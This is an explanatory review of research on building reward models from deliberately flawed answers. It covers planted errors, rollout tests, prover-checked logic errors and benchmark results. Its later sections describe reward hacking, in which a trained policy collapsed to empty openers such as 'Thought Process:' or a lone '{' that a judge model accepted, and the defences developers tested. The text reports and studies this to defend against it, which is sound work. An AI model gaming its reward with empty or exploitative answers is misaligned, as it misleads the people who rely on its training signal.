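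A model may be a poor checker when no final answer is available. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, filtering ordinary preference pairs with language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while filtering by people improved it by 2.3. In a related test, human labels added 0.4 points when the labelers saw only the conversation and the two answers, and 3.2 when they also had written guidelines, search engines and other tools. Checking planted flaws is easier if the checker receives the original answer and a description of the intended flaw, but the checker still has to decide whether the change made the answer worse.

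#### Labels that are certain by construction

When a program edits text by rule, checking that it made each edit can take almost no work. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) had a program replace the first number in each of 50 sentences, but deliberately made it skip 20. Comparing each sentence with its original caught all 20 skips.

There is no such comparison for a wrong answer that a model writes freely. In the same paper, Ballı describes a setting that limited a model's wrong answers in Turkish to five tokens, so they broke off after a few words. Another model, acting as judge, picked the right answer 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and Ballı had an explanation for it before reading the generated text and finding the fault. Raising the limit removed the gap. Ballı recommends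 reading 15 to 20 raw items from each source before calculating anything.

However, comparing strings can show that the text changed, but not that the answer got worse. We can be certain it got worse only when the change must break something, as when a program fails its tests or the final number changes in an arithmetic problem with one right answer. This is easiest to ensure for flaws that are simple to describe, which a reward model may already be good at catching.

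#### The rollout test

A developer can test a flaw in a chain of reasoning by checking whether solutions that continue from it still reach the right answer. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Self-Play Critic. A flaw writer replaces one correct step of a mathematical solution with a flawed one. Another model then completes the solution several times from each version of the step. The flawed step passes only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the right answer and none of those from the flawed step do.

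In the museum answer, the flaw writer might change the price of a child's ticket to "£12 ÷ 2 = £5". If the solver corrects the error in even one of four rollouts and reaches the right answer, £42, the flawed step fails the test. A harmless edit is unlikely to pass by chance. If the solver still had a 75% success rate after the edit, all four rollouts would end in a wrong answer only 0.4% of the time.

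The steps that pass go to a critic, a model that writes a short analysis and judges whether the step is correct. The flaw writer wins if the critic misses the error. Both models start from the same 7-billion-parameter model and improve through reinforcement learning. The share of the flaw writer's steps that passed the rollout test rose from 21.5% to 33.6% after two rounds of training. In another version, Chen and colleagues left the failed steps out of the flaw writer's training data, so it learned only from whether it had fooled the critic. The share that passed then fell to 12.1%. A flaw writer trained only to avoid detection can drift towards writing steps that contain no error.

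The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the errors, rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after one round of training and 77.7% after two. Guessing would give 50%, since the researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong steps. The second round helped only when the flaws were hard enough. In one variant, the flaw writer fooled the newest critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on the resulting data lowered accuracy to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the critic overfitted to the easy flaws. The 77.7% came from pairing the flaw writer with an older critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. The critic gives its verdict in text, so these results may not carry over to a reward model that outputs only a score.

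Rollouts measure whether a step leads to the right answer, which can differ from whether the step is correct. A solver can recover from a real error, and a correct but unhelpful step can cause it to fail. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) show how much this can matter in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They labelled a step as correct if any of eight rollouts from it succeeded, then trained a process reward model on the labels. The model scored 40.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 46.5 for one trained on a language model's labels for the same 860,000 solutions and 56.5 for one trained on about 264,000 samples with human labels. They also tried keeping only the solutions where rollouts and the language model agreed on where the error was. Training on these, about 40% of the total, worked about as well as training on the full set with the language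 model's labels.

Self-Play Critic avoids part of this problem by discarding a flawed step if the solver recovers from it, rather than labelling the step correct. It also requires the solver to succeed from the original step, which rules out problems the solver can't do anyway. But the test needs problems with known answers, and it will reject many genuine errors if the solver is good at correcting itself.

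### Do subtler flaws teach more?

Judging by the gradient weights, flaws that are harder to spot should be more useful for training, but an experiment by Li and colleagues found no such advantage. They built a reward model for text about images by training a single linear layer on top of a frozen vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. It learned to score a human-written caption above a copy in which a program had changed words for colour, number, size or position, such as turning a red fence blue. They changed one, three or all of these words or phrases in the same 21,521 captions.

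| Spans changed per rejected caption | Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 82.0% | 67.3% | 70.9% |
| Three | 97.3% | 67.3% | 71.3% |
| All (13.6 on average) | 99.6% | 68.1% | 70.7% |

The training task became much easier, but accuracy on the two benchmarks barely changed. Li and colleagues ran each setting only once, and the differences between benchmark scores are small enough to be chance. Single edits did better on VL-RewardBench's general questions, with 63.0% against 54.7% for changing everything, but there are only 181 pairs of these, so the gap is about 15 answers.

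One reason may be that the linear layer can only reweight what the frozen model represents. Changing more colours and numbers probably moves the representation further in much the same direction, so the layer learns a similar rule from few edits or many. A reward model that trains all its parameters could still learn finer distinctions from single edits. The experiment also varied the number of flaws, and a caption with one blatant error is not necessarily subtler than one with three obscure errors. Even so, the experiment is evidence against judging flawed answers by how often a reward model misses them.

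Very crude flaws failed. Li and colleagues trained the whole model using captions of different images as the rejected answers. It reached 99% accuracy on the training task but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3%, because the model had learned a shortcut based on length and style. Training on edited captions of the same image instead gave 58.2%. So what the two captions have in common seems to matter more than the number of errors that separate them.

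The kind of error also matters. Li and colleagues divided the edited captions by whether CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, scored them lower than the originals. With a 4-billion-parameter base model, training on edits that CLIP detected gave 76.5% accuracy on hallucination questions, compared with 72.1% for edits it missed. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens and misses any later edit, so this isn't a clean test of subtlety, but the result doesn't support the idea that less noticeable edits are better for training.

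Difficulty also depends on which mistakes the reward model will face. Reward models trained on edited captions ranked the original caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. But when they chose among 16 captions written by a policy, the captions they picked mentioned absent objects about as often as the policy's default caption. Li and colleagues then trained the linear layer on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own right and wrong outputs, sorted by automatic checks. The share of chosen captions with absent objects fell 5.1 percentage points below the default, even though accuracy on VL-RewardBench dropped from 67.9% to 61.5%. They used the same object check to label some of the training pairs and to measure the improvement, so the captions may not have become more accurate in other respects.

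## Do planted errors teach a reward model to notice mistakes?

The reward models that Li and colleagues trained on edited captions caught the errors that developers plant but missed the errors that models make on their own. A reward model for ordinary text could have the same weakness.

### From planted biases to planted errors

An early dataset of planted errors grew out of a study of bias. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, ran six models as judges on existing tests and looked for patterns in the wrong answers that the judges preferred. They gathered or wrote more examples of each suspected pattern and kept the pattern only if it misled most of the judges. They rejected suspected biases involving bullet points and a friendly tone but kept six others, including preferences for longer answers and for answers with specific figures and sources.

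Park and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that displayed these biases, but they struggled to get the intended bias at the right level of difficulty. Naming an error worked better than naming a bias. Their final prompts ask for one of five errors, and each includes a sample bad reply to the request "Describe a type of bird":

- Wrong fact: the reply describes the kookaburra well but calls it native to Korea.
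- Incomplete answer: the reply calls the kookaburra a medium-sized Australian bird and stops.
- Irrelevant parts: the reply drifts from the kookaburra to Australia's tourist attractions.
- Omitted parts: the reply explains what birds are in general and never picks a type.
- Departure from the instruction: the reply again explains birds in general, in almost the same words, so the last two categories overlap.

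GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the flawed replies, first explaining how each would go wrong. Park and colleagues then had GPT-4 check each reply and kept only those it judged incorrect. The good answers came from existing datasets. In one pair, the flawed reply is a sensible guide to opening an online store, except that it tells the owner to get a physical shop first.

The rest of the dataset consists of off-topic answers, made much like the similar-instruction answers in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. Here GPT-4 answered the altered instruction, while a weaker model or an existing dataset supplied the answer to the original one. For a request to list ten ways to save energy, the good answer is a bare list, and the rejected one is a long explanation of ten ways to save water. A reward model that scores answers by thoroughness will rank the rejected answer higher.

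Finally, Park and colleagues discarded every pair that two existing judges both ranked correctly. Together with the earlier checks, this removed about 60% of the candidates and left 8,504 pairs, of which 5,442 contain a planted error and 3,062 an off-topic answer. Keeping only difficult pairs tends to increase the share of wrong labels. GPT-4 checked the erroneous replies, but this was a modest safeguard because it had also written 4,398 of the 5,442.

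### What the reward model gained

To test the data, Park and colleagues started from FsfairX, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters. They trained a second reward model on the new pairs plus 71,500 pairs from FsfairX's own training data, then averaged the two models' weights. They chose this over simply training FsfairX further because further training can erase what a model already does well.

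The average score on RewardBench rose from 85.8 for FsfairX to 89.8 for the merged model. Most of the gain came from Chat Hard, a group of trick questions and subtle errors, where accuracy rose from 65.1% to 80.7%. Accuracy also rose from 86.4% to 90.6% on reasoning and from 87.8% to 89.0% on safety. On easy chat questions, it fell from 99.4% to 97.2%, or by about eight of 358 pairs.

The merging makes it harder to attribute all of the improvement to the planted errors. Combining the weights of two reward models can help by itself, and Park and colleagues compare the merged model with the unmerged FsfairX. A fairer comparison would merge FsfairX with a second model trained on the 71,500 ordinary pairs and no flawed ones.

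They also wrote or collected 80 pairs to test the six biases directly. The paper counts each pair twice, once in each order, which makes sense for a judge that reads both answers together. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order cannot affect its scores, and the table counts each pair once.

| Bias | The tempting wrong answer | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Is longer than the good one | 7 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
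| Concreteness | Has figures, sources or technical terms | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Empty reference | Makes up the text that the user forgot to include | 7 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| Content continuation | Continues the user's text instead of doing the task | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Nested instruction | Answers a question inside the user's text | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Familiar knowledge | Gives a well-known fact or saying that doesn't fit the request | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

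Accuracy on length doubled from 41.2% to 82.4%, while accuracy on familiar knowledge fell from 91.7% to 58.3%, but these changes come from only seven and four pairs respectively. If each changed pair is equally likely to go either way, all four will go the same way one time in eight, so the loss on familiar knowledge could easily be chance. All seven will go the same way one time in 64, which makes the gain on length more believable. That gain is also to be expected, because Park and colleagues deliberately made the rejected answers longer than the good ones.

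Overall, the reward model went from 57 correct pairs to 62. A judge trained with the same data improved much more, from 66.3% to 85.0%. On empty references, the judge went from 34.6% to 92.3%, while the reward model got slightly worse. Park and colleagues suggest that reward models start out better because they learn by direct comparison, but the merging may also have diluted what the second reward model had learned.

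The paper acknowledges the dataset's limits. It may not cover all six biases, because the researchers planted errors and left GPT-4 to supply the tempting features. A collection of counterexamples also pushes a model towards the opposite bias, so the paper recommends the dataset only as a supplement to ordinary preference data. The researchers also wrote some of the test answers by hand, so real models may seldom produce similar ones.

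### Which part of the data helped

Park and colleagues also trained the judge with one part of the dataset left out at a time. They tested these versions on LLMBar, which measures whether a judge can pick the answer that follows the instruction, and on HHH Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They also tested them on human preferences between ordinary model answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat prompts.

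| Flawed answers in the judge's training data | LLMBar | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors and off-topic answers | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |
| Planted errors only | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Off-topic answers only | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

Removing the off-topic answers lowered the LLMBar score by 14.2 points and had almost no effect elsewhere, probably because many of LLMBar's rejected answers are also off-topic. *RewardBench* (2024) reuses 419 LLMBar pairs and reports that in 92 of them, GPT-4 wrote the rejected answer in response to a similar instruction. Park and colleagues took their off-topic method from this part of LLMBar. Another 134 pairs take the rejected answer from a related instruction in an existing dataset. So in more than half of the 419 pairs, the rejected answer responds to a different request, as it does in the training data, and a judge could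 do well by learning to spot this one flaw.

The same overlap affects the reward model's best result, the rise from 65.1% to 80.7% on Chat Hard. LLMBar supplies 419 of the 456 pairs in that set, so the rise doesn't show how well the reward model handles other kinds of mistake.

Removing the planted errors from the training data lowered accuracy by three to five points on every test. This is better evidence of a general benefit, especially on MT-Bench, which has no planted errors. However, the model trained was a judge rather than a reward model, and the planted errors make up almost two thirds of the dataset, so some of the drop may come from having less training data.

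LLMBar has 47 pairs in which GPT-4 wrote a deliberately unhelpful answer to the original instruction, much as Park and colleagues did to make their planted errors. Adding their whole dataset to the judge's training raised accuracy on these pairs only from 59.6% to 60.6%, or one more correct verdict out of 94. The planted errors may therefore have helped in some way other than teaching the judge to find such errors, for instance by making it wary of GPT-4's style.

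### Planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones

An outside test compared the merged reward model with FsfairX on both planted and natural errors. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers to general questions, and had people check the results. For mathematics and programming, they sampled GPT-4o several times on each problem and took one correct and one incorrect answer, so these errors were natural. They prepared each answer in three styles, which allows correct and incorrect answers to be compared in the same style.

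| Wrong answers, in the same style as the right ones | FsfairX | Merged with the OffsetBias model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted factual errors | 72.1% | 80.7% |
| Natural errors in mathematics | 65.3% | 64.2% |
| Natural errors in code | 54.1% | 53.7% |

The reward model got better at noticing planted errors but not natural ones. However, the two sets of errors also differ in subject. Finding a mistake in a program takes different abilities from finding a wrong date, and the OffsetBias prompts mostly ask for general knowledge and advice. The table alone can't show whether the gap in improvement comes from how the errors arose or from their subject matter.

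*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested factual accuracy using wrong answers that models gave naturally and others that models gave when told to make subtle factual errors. Reward models had the most trouble when all the wrong answers were natural. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, but the result suggests that planted errors are easier to catch even when the subject stays the same. High accuracy on planted errors may therefore overstate how well a reward model will catch a policy's own mistakes.

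### Errors that a prover can confirm

Natural-looking errors are hard to produce on demand, but logic at least allows a developer to be certain that a step is wrong. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from symbolic rules and write the text last. Suppose a museum has two rules. Every visitor gets either a discount or an audio guide, never both, and every visitor carries either an audio guide or a printed map, never both. Ana has no discount. A correct chain of reasoning is:

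1. Ana has no discount, so she has an audio guide.
2. She has an audio guide, so she has no map.

The method builds such a chain with a symbolic prover, a program that checks whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. It then picks a step and plants an error that suits the rule used there. For example, it can misread an "either-or" rule as meaning the two things go together, which turns the first step into "Ana has no discount, so she has no audio guide." The prover recalculates the later steps from this false statement and concludes that Ana has a map. The flawed chain is consistent after the error, unlike the museum answers that simple text edits produced.

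The prover tests whether the false statement in the flawed chain could follow from the earlier steps. If it could, the method discards the example. When the error is faulty reasoning for a true statement, the method instead checks whether the step uses a rule backwards, relies on something not yet established, or reasons in a circle. Finally, the method puts both chains into ordinary language with the same names and background, so that they differ mainly in their reasoning.

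The 20,000 training examples contain eleven types of error:

| Type of error | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Treating "either-or" as "both or neither" | 18.1% |
| Treating "either-or" as allowing both | 18.0% |
| Confusing "and" with "or" | 18.0% |
| Ignoring a necessary condition | 9.7% |
| Breaking an "if-then" rule | 7.3% |
| Using an "if-then" rule backwards | 6.5% |
| Repeating a step that adds nothing | 5.9% |
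| Circular support | 4.7% |
| Evaluating only part of a condition | 4.6% |
| Using a fact before establishing it | 4.3% |
| Drawing a conclusion from an "if" that is false | 2.9% |

Confusions about "and", "or" and "either-or" make up 54% of the examples. Chi and Wang explain that these errors arise easily from the rule templates, so their share reflects the templates rather than how language models reason. But about a fifth of the examples have errors in the structure of the argument, and these are valuable because a check of the final answer can miss them. In one example about a baker, the flawed chain skips a necessary step but still reaches the right conclusion.

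The label for repeated steps is more questionable. Repeating a true statement is tedious but not a mistake, and a process reward model that learns to penalise repetition could discourage a policy from checking its own work.

### How far the logic training carried over

Chi and Wang trained process reward models on these examples, labelling the first wrong step and everything after it as wrong. They used the models to choose among eight solutions to problems from seven existing sets of logic and language questions, scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 52.8% when the untrained model chose and 59.1% when the trained model did. With Qwen 2.5 7B, it rose from 56.7% to 61.5%.

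Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer among the eight, takes less compute. For Qwen, it gave 54.0%, so the process reward model was clearly better. The Llama comparison is unreliable. On one set, the paper reports 72.0% accuracy for majority voting, but it also reports that only 60.4% of the problems had a correct solution among the eight, which is the highest accuracy any method of choosing could reach. On the other six sets, the process reward model averages 59.5% and majority voting 59.1%, so they are practically tied.

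The harder test was mathematics, which the training data did not contain. For this, Chi and Wang used ProcessBench, which draws on four sets of problems. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains, its main score, F1, combines two accuracies. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which a model finds the first mistake, and c is the share of correct solutions that it accepts as correct, then

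F1 = 2ac / (a + c).

The F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 4.1 without training to 10.0 with 5,000 synthetic examples and 19.2 with all 20,000. The steady rise suggests that something carried over from the synthetic examples, but the low starting score exaggerates how much. A model that accepts every correct solution and finds 2% of the mistakes has an F1 of about 4, even if it has a good sense of which steps are suspicious. Becoming more willing to call a step wrong would be enough to raise its score.

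*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this reading. It measures how often a correct ProcessBench step gets a higher score than a wrong one, which does not depend on the model's cutoff between them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.4% without any training, compared with 50% for guessing. So the untrained model could tell the steps apart to some extent, despite an F1 of 4.1.

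The final F1 is also low, at most 21.3 on any of the four problem sets. Since the smaller of the two accuracies can't exceed F1, the process reward model either failed to find the first mistake in more than three quarters of the flawed solutions in each set or rejected more than three quarters of the correct ones. The process reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on labelled mathematical solutions scored between 40.1 and 56.5, but they used a different base model and were trained on the same subject as the test.

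Kamoi and colleagues also used formal tools, but they labeled models' own mistakes instead of planting new ones. They had Llama and Qwen solve formal logic problems and write formal proofs, then used a program to check every step. Training on 40,000 of these steps raised Llama's ProcessBench score from 67.4% to 77.3% and Qwen's from 75.9% to 85.8%. These results can't be compared directly with Chi and Wang's because the measures and training data differ. Half of the steps also came from proofs about word problems, which are closer to the test. Still, the results show that formal training data can help with ordinary mathematics, and that developers who have a prover may not need to plant errors.

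Models trained on planted errors can still miss natural ones, even when the two closely match. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to notice and correct errors in their own work. For multiplication, they used a program to plant errors modelled on those that similar models made. When they drew 10,000 planted errors for each of 100 natural ones, the exact natural error appeared at least 95% of the time. Yet after training, a model based on Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the planted errors and only 20% of the natural ones. A model based on Qwen 2.5 did better, recognising 100% of the planted errors and 78% of the natural ones.

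Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the context in which errors occur. A program plants an error at a random point, but a model makes errors where it rates the wrong step as correct, and a similar model checking that step is likely to miss the error. The experiment tested self-correction in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, not reward models. The explanation could still apply to a reward model built from the same language model as the policy, since the two would tend to misjudge the same steps.

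### Which mistakes can planted errors teach?

Planted errors work best when the reward model can find the flaw by comparing the answer with the prompt. If the user writes that children pay half price and the answer charges them the full £12, the two texts contain everything needed to catch the mistake. The same is true of an off-topic answer, a missing part or a misused rule. Reward models have become very good at spotting off-topic answers. Skywork-Reward-V2, which *One Bias After Another* (2026) lists as the leader on RewardBench 2, picks the right answer over three off-topic ones 98.4% of the time.

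A reward model can miss an error even when the text contains all the information needed to spot it, because the model must also be able to do the check. The same model scores only 66.3% at finding the one answer out of four that obeys a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u", and 77.6% on mathematics. Training on more planted arithmetic errors will not help much if the reward model cannot do the arithmetic.

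Factual errors are different again, because a reward model can detect them only if it has already learned the relevant facts. For example, it must have learned that general entry to the British Museum is free to detect the error in an answer that says entry costs £12. Training on planted errors can teach the model to give more weight to facts it has already learned, which may be why the OffsetBias model improved by more than eight points on planted factual errors. But a few thousand pairs cannot teach it the facts that future answers will get wrong.

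Results from two reward models that Malik and colleagues trained are consistent with this distinction. The one based on Llama 3.1 70B beat the one based on the 8B version on factual accuracy, by 81.3% to 74.3%, and on mathematics, by 69.9% to 61.7%. It did slightly worse on off-topic answers and precise instructions. The two models' training settings may have differed. Size alone also doesn't determine accuracy, since Skywork-Reward-V2 reaches 84.6% on factual accuracy with 8 billion parameters and a much larger set of preference pairs.

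A reward model's scores do not show whether it lacks a fact or fails to use it. In an example from Liu and colleagues' RM-Bench, one reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". A developer can test this by asking the underlying language model whether the thought experiment illustrates superposition or entanglement. If it answers correctly, planted errors may teach the reward model to use that knowledge. If it doesn't, the developer needs a more knowledgeable base model or a way for the reward model to look things up.

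## Do answers cut short teach a reward model to reject empty ones?

Park and colleagues chose the errors in OffsetBias without seeing what a policy would do when trained against their reward model. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) first saw a policy exploit a reward model, then made flawed answers to match the exploit.

### The policy that stopped answering

The reward model in this experiment was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model with 72 billion parameters. It received a question, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and output YES if the two answers matched and NO if they didn't. It is called a generative reward model because it gives its verdict in text. The policy received a reward of 1 for each YES and 0 for each NO.

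The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, trained on 30,000 questions. During training, its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The reward model accepted about 90% of these responses. On the museum question, such a policy would write only "Thought Process:" and probably get the same reward as for answering £42.

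An opening phrase that is rewarded nine times out of ten gives the policy a higher average reward than an honest attempt at any question it gets right less often than that. The training included a KL penalty, but it was too weak to keep the policy near its starting point.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar result with a different reward model. After about 450 training iterations, the policy began to output a single "{" or long stretches of meaningless text.

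### Training on first sentences

For the repair, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 labelled answers from *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025). A policy had answered 40,000 school and college questions four times each, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer.

Zhao and colleagues then sampled 20,000 of the questions and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it NO. For the museum question, that sentence might be, "To find the total cost, we first need the price of each ticket." Most of these sentences contain nothing towards an answer, whereas the incomplete answers in OffsetBias at least named a bird.

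The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples and called the result Master-RM. Each example has one answer rather than a preference pair, and the loss is −log P(correct label). As with the Bradley-Terry loss, examples the model already labels correctly with high confidence have little weight.

The test used ten responses that contain no answer: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. Zhao and colleagues checked that none of them appeared among the training examples. Some still closely resemble the planted flaws, since GPT-4o-mini's first sentences often begin with "To solve the problem". The punctuation marks are a better test of whether the training generalizes to other kinds of empty response.

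### How much the truncated answers added

Zhao and colleagues tested each response on the questions from five benchmarks. Every YES was a mistake, so the share of YES verdicts is the false positive rate. The last column gives the highest rate for any single response on any single benchmark.

| Reward model | Average false positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
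| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| The 7B model trained on the 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The 7B model trained on those and the 20,000 truncated answers (Master-RM) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, which took the 7B model from 12.6% to 1.1%. The truncated answers removed one more percentage point. The labels for the ordinary training came from the 72B model, which is far easier to fool, yet the 7B model did not inherit this weakness. This is probably because the policy's answers seldom consisted of only an opening phrase, so few of the labels were wrong in this way.

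The truncated answers mattered on only one of the five benchmarks, NaturalReasoning, which has open-ended questions from many fields. On the other four, the model with ordinary training was already wrong at most 0.5% of the time. On NaturalReasoning, it accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time and "Thought process:" 10.9%, while Master-RM accepted them 0.1% and 2.0% of the time. Since the planted flaws were all full sentences, the improvement on a blank space suggests that Master-RM learned something about missing answers, beyond the wording of a typical first sentence. A 32-billion-parameter version had a higher worst case, 5.4%, but Zhao and colleagues did not train a 32B model without the truncated answers for comparison.

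The worst cases matter more than the average because a policy can exploit a reward model with a single phrase. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts which phrase a policy will exploit by multiplying how often the policy writes it by how often the reward model accepts it. In the paper's main runs, with 256 answers per training step, no phrase took over unless it was expected to receive at least 1.92 rewards per step at the start. By that standard, a policy trained on NaturalReasoning would have to start out writing "Thought process:" in about 1% of its answers to exploit the 72B model, compared with about 7% for the 7B model with ordinary training and 38% for Master-RM. This is a rough guide, because Lyu and colleagues trained a small policy on mathematics for 300 steps, but it shows why cutting the false positive rate for a single phrase from 11% to 2% could be useful.

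Ordinary training doesn't always protect a reward model. Lyu and colleagues also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to check answers, which the policy in *From Accuracy to Robustness* had exploited. It accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the model it was built from accepted it on only 13%. Yet the fine-tuned model judged real answers more accurately (97.9% against 93.3%). A developer who measures only accuracy on real answers would therefore pick the more exploitable model.

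### Does the model treat short answers as wrong?

All 20,000 added examples are short and labelled NO, so a reward model trained on them might reject "£42" as well as "Thought process:".

The ordinary examples make the reward model less likely to learn to reject answers just for being short. Su and colleagues show the model only the last line of each response, which is often something like "Therefore, the answer is £42." The training data thus already contained many short, correct answers labelled YES, which a rule based on length alone would get wrong.

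Adding the truncated answers barely changed general accuracy. On VerifyBench, which tests how well models compare answers with a reference, accuracy fell from 95.00% to 94.45%. On the benchmark's hard part, it rose from 82.50% to 84.40%. The published scores are multiples of 0.05 and 0.1 points, which implies about 2,000 and 1,000 test items, so the drop is about 11 verdicts and the rise about 19. Either change could be due to chance. Agreement with human verdicts on 500 answers was also almost the same, falling from 0.91 to 0.90 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

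*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) provides a more direct test. Master-RM accepted 99.75% of the correct answers in that paper, or all but about three in 1,200. The model trained without truncated answers accepted 99.25%. The correct answers seem to have been just the reference answer, in some cases after a few words such as "So the answer is". This is good evidence that Master-RM did not learn to reject answers simply for being short.

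Two kinds of short answer would be a harder test of this worry. The first is a correct answer worded differently from the reference, such as "forty-two pounds" for "£42". Hugging Face's *Master RM* page, where developers can download the model, demonstrates it on such an answer ("heqin chen" for the reference "Chen Heqin") but doesn't show the result. The second is a complete answer that begins like one of the planted flaws, such as "To find the total, we add £24 and £18, which makes £42." A model that had learned to reject answers based on their opening words would reject this one. Zhao and colleagues report no test of this kind.

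A few such sentences may even be in the training data with the wrong label, because cutting an answer short guarantees a flaw only if the remaining part doesn't contain the answer. On an easy question, GPT-4o-mini could give the answer in its first sentence, and the paper describes no check for this. The request for step-by-step solutions should make such cases rare, but the risk is higher on easier questions.

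### Removing the question from the prompt

A developer can also make a reward model accept fewer empty answers without any training, by showing it only the policy's answer and the reference, not the question. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's answer. An empty answer would then pass when the model's own solution is right. Leaving out the question prevents the model from solving it.

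| Benchmark | 72B model, with the question | 72B model, without it | 7B model, with the question | 7B model, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject exam questions | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

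These are average false positive rates for the untrained models. Without the question, the 7B model averages 1.9% over the five benchmarks, close to the 1.1% it reached with 160,000 training examples. Its worst case is still 22.2%, for the word "Solution" on MATH. For the 72B model, leaving out the question works very well on mathematics but fails on NaturalReasoning, where the model still accepts half of the empty answers. Truncated answers helped most on that same benchmark, so leaving out the question can't fully replace them.

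Removing the question can also make a correct answer impossible to recognise. If the museum question were multiple choice, with "C" as the reference, a reward model without the options could not match the correct answer, "£42", to "C". Zhao and colleagues measured only how often reward models accept empty answers with this prompt, so the prompt's effect on correct ones is unknown. They recommend the prompt for mathematics and advise caution elsewhere.

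Asking the reward model to reason before giving a verdict, then taking the majority of five verdicts, was less reliable. It lowered the 72B model's average false positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Later tests and the missing training run

Li and colleagues repeated the test on four of the five benchmarks and confirmed that Master-RM accepts almost none of the ten original responses. They then tried a large pool of other short strings that had fooled general-purpose models. This test used a much stricter standard, counting a question as a failure if even one string got a YES.

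| Benchmark | 7B model with ordinary training | Master-RM |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 2.25% | 2.25% |
| MATH | 10.77% | 9.63% |
| GSM8K | 9.18% | 8.86% |
| Multi-subject exam questions | 2.48% | 2.33% |

The truncated answers made almost no difference here, but these are the four benchmarks where they had made almost no difference before. Li and colleagues left out NaturalReasoning, so their test can't show whether the benefit on that benchmark extends to new strings. They also incorrectly describe Master-RM as trained on the ten test phrases, so their comparison with a "Master-RM recipe" on another reward model doesn't test the effect of truncation.

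None of these tests shows what happens when a policy trains against Master-RM. Zhao and colleagues didn't try it, even though their work started from a collapsed training run. The model's Hugging Face page provides scripts for such a run but reports no results, and Lyu and colleagues did not include Master-RM among their seven reward models. Su and colleagues did train policies against the version without truncated answers, and accuracy improved. So it is uncertain whether the truncated answers would prevent a collapse or whether none would have occurred without them.

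The nearest substitute is an experiment by Li and colleagues with a different reward model, Qwen3-30B. They fine-tuned it on correct answers labelled YES and on three kinds of bad answer labelled NO: strings that had fooled similar models, the same strings inside a plausible sentence, and ordinary wrong answers. They then trained a policy with half a billion parameters on 500 competition problems, ten times with the original reward model and ten times with the fine-tuned one. They counted a run as collapsed if the reward model accepted at least 200 wrong answers among the 8,000 answers the policy wrote. Five of the ten runs with the original model collapsed, and none with the fine-tuned model did. On school mathematics, three runs with the original model collapsed, and again none with the fine-tuned model did.

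Most of the wrong answers accepted in the original runs were completely empty. Across both sets of problems, the original reward model accepted 11,594 empty answers and the repaired one accepted 74. Li and colleagues had built the training examples from strings, not from empty answers, so the repair also protected against an exploit that the policy found by itself. But in two of the ten repaired runs on competition problems, the policy's answers still shrank to fewer than 30 words on average.

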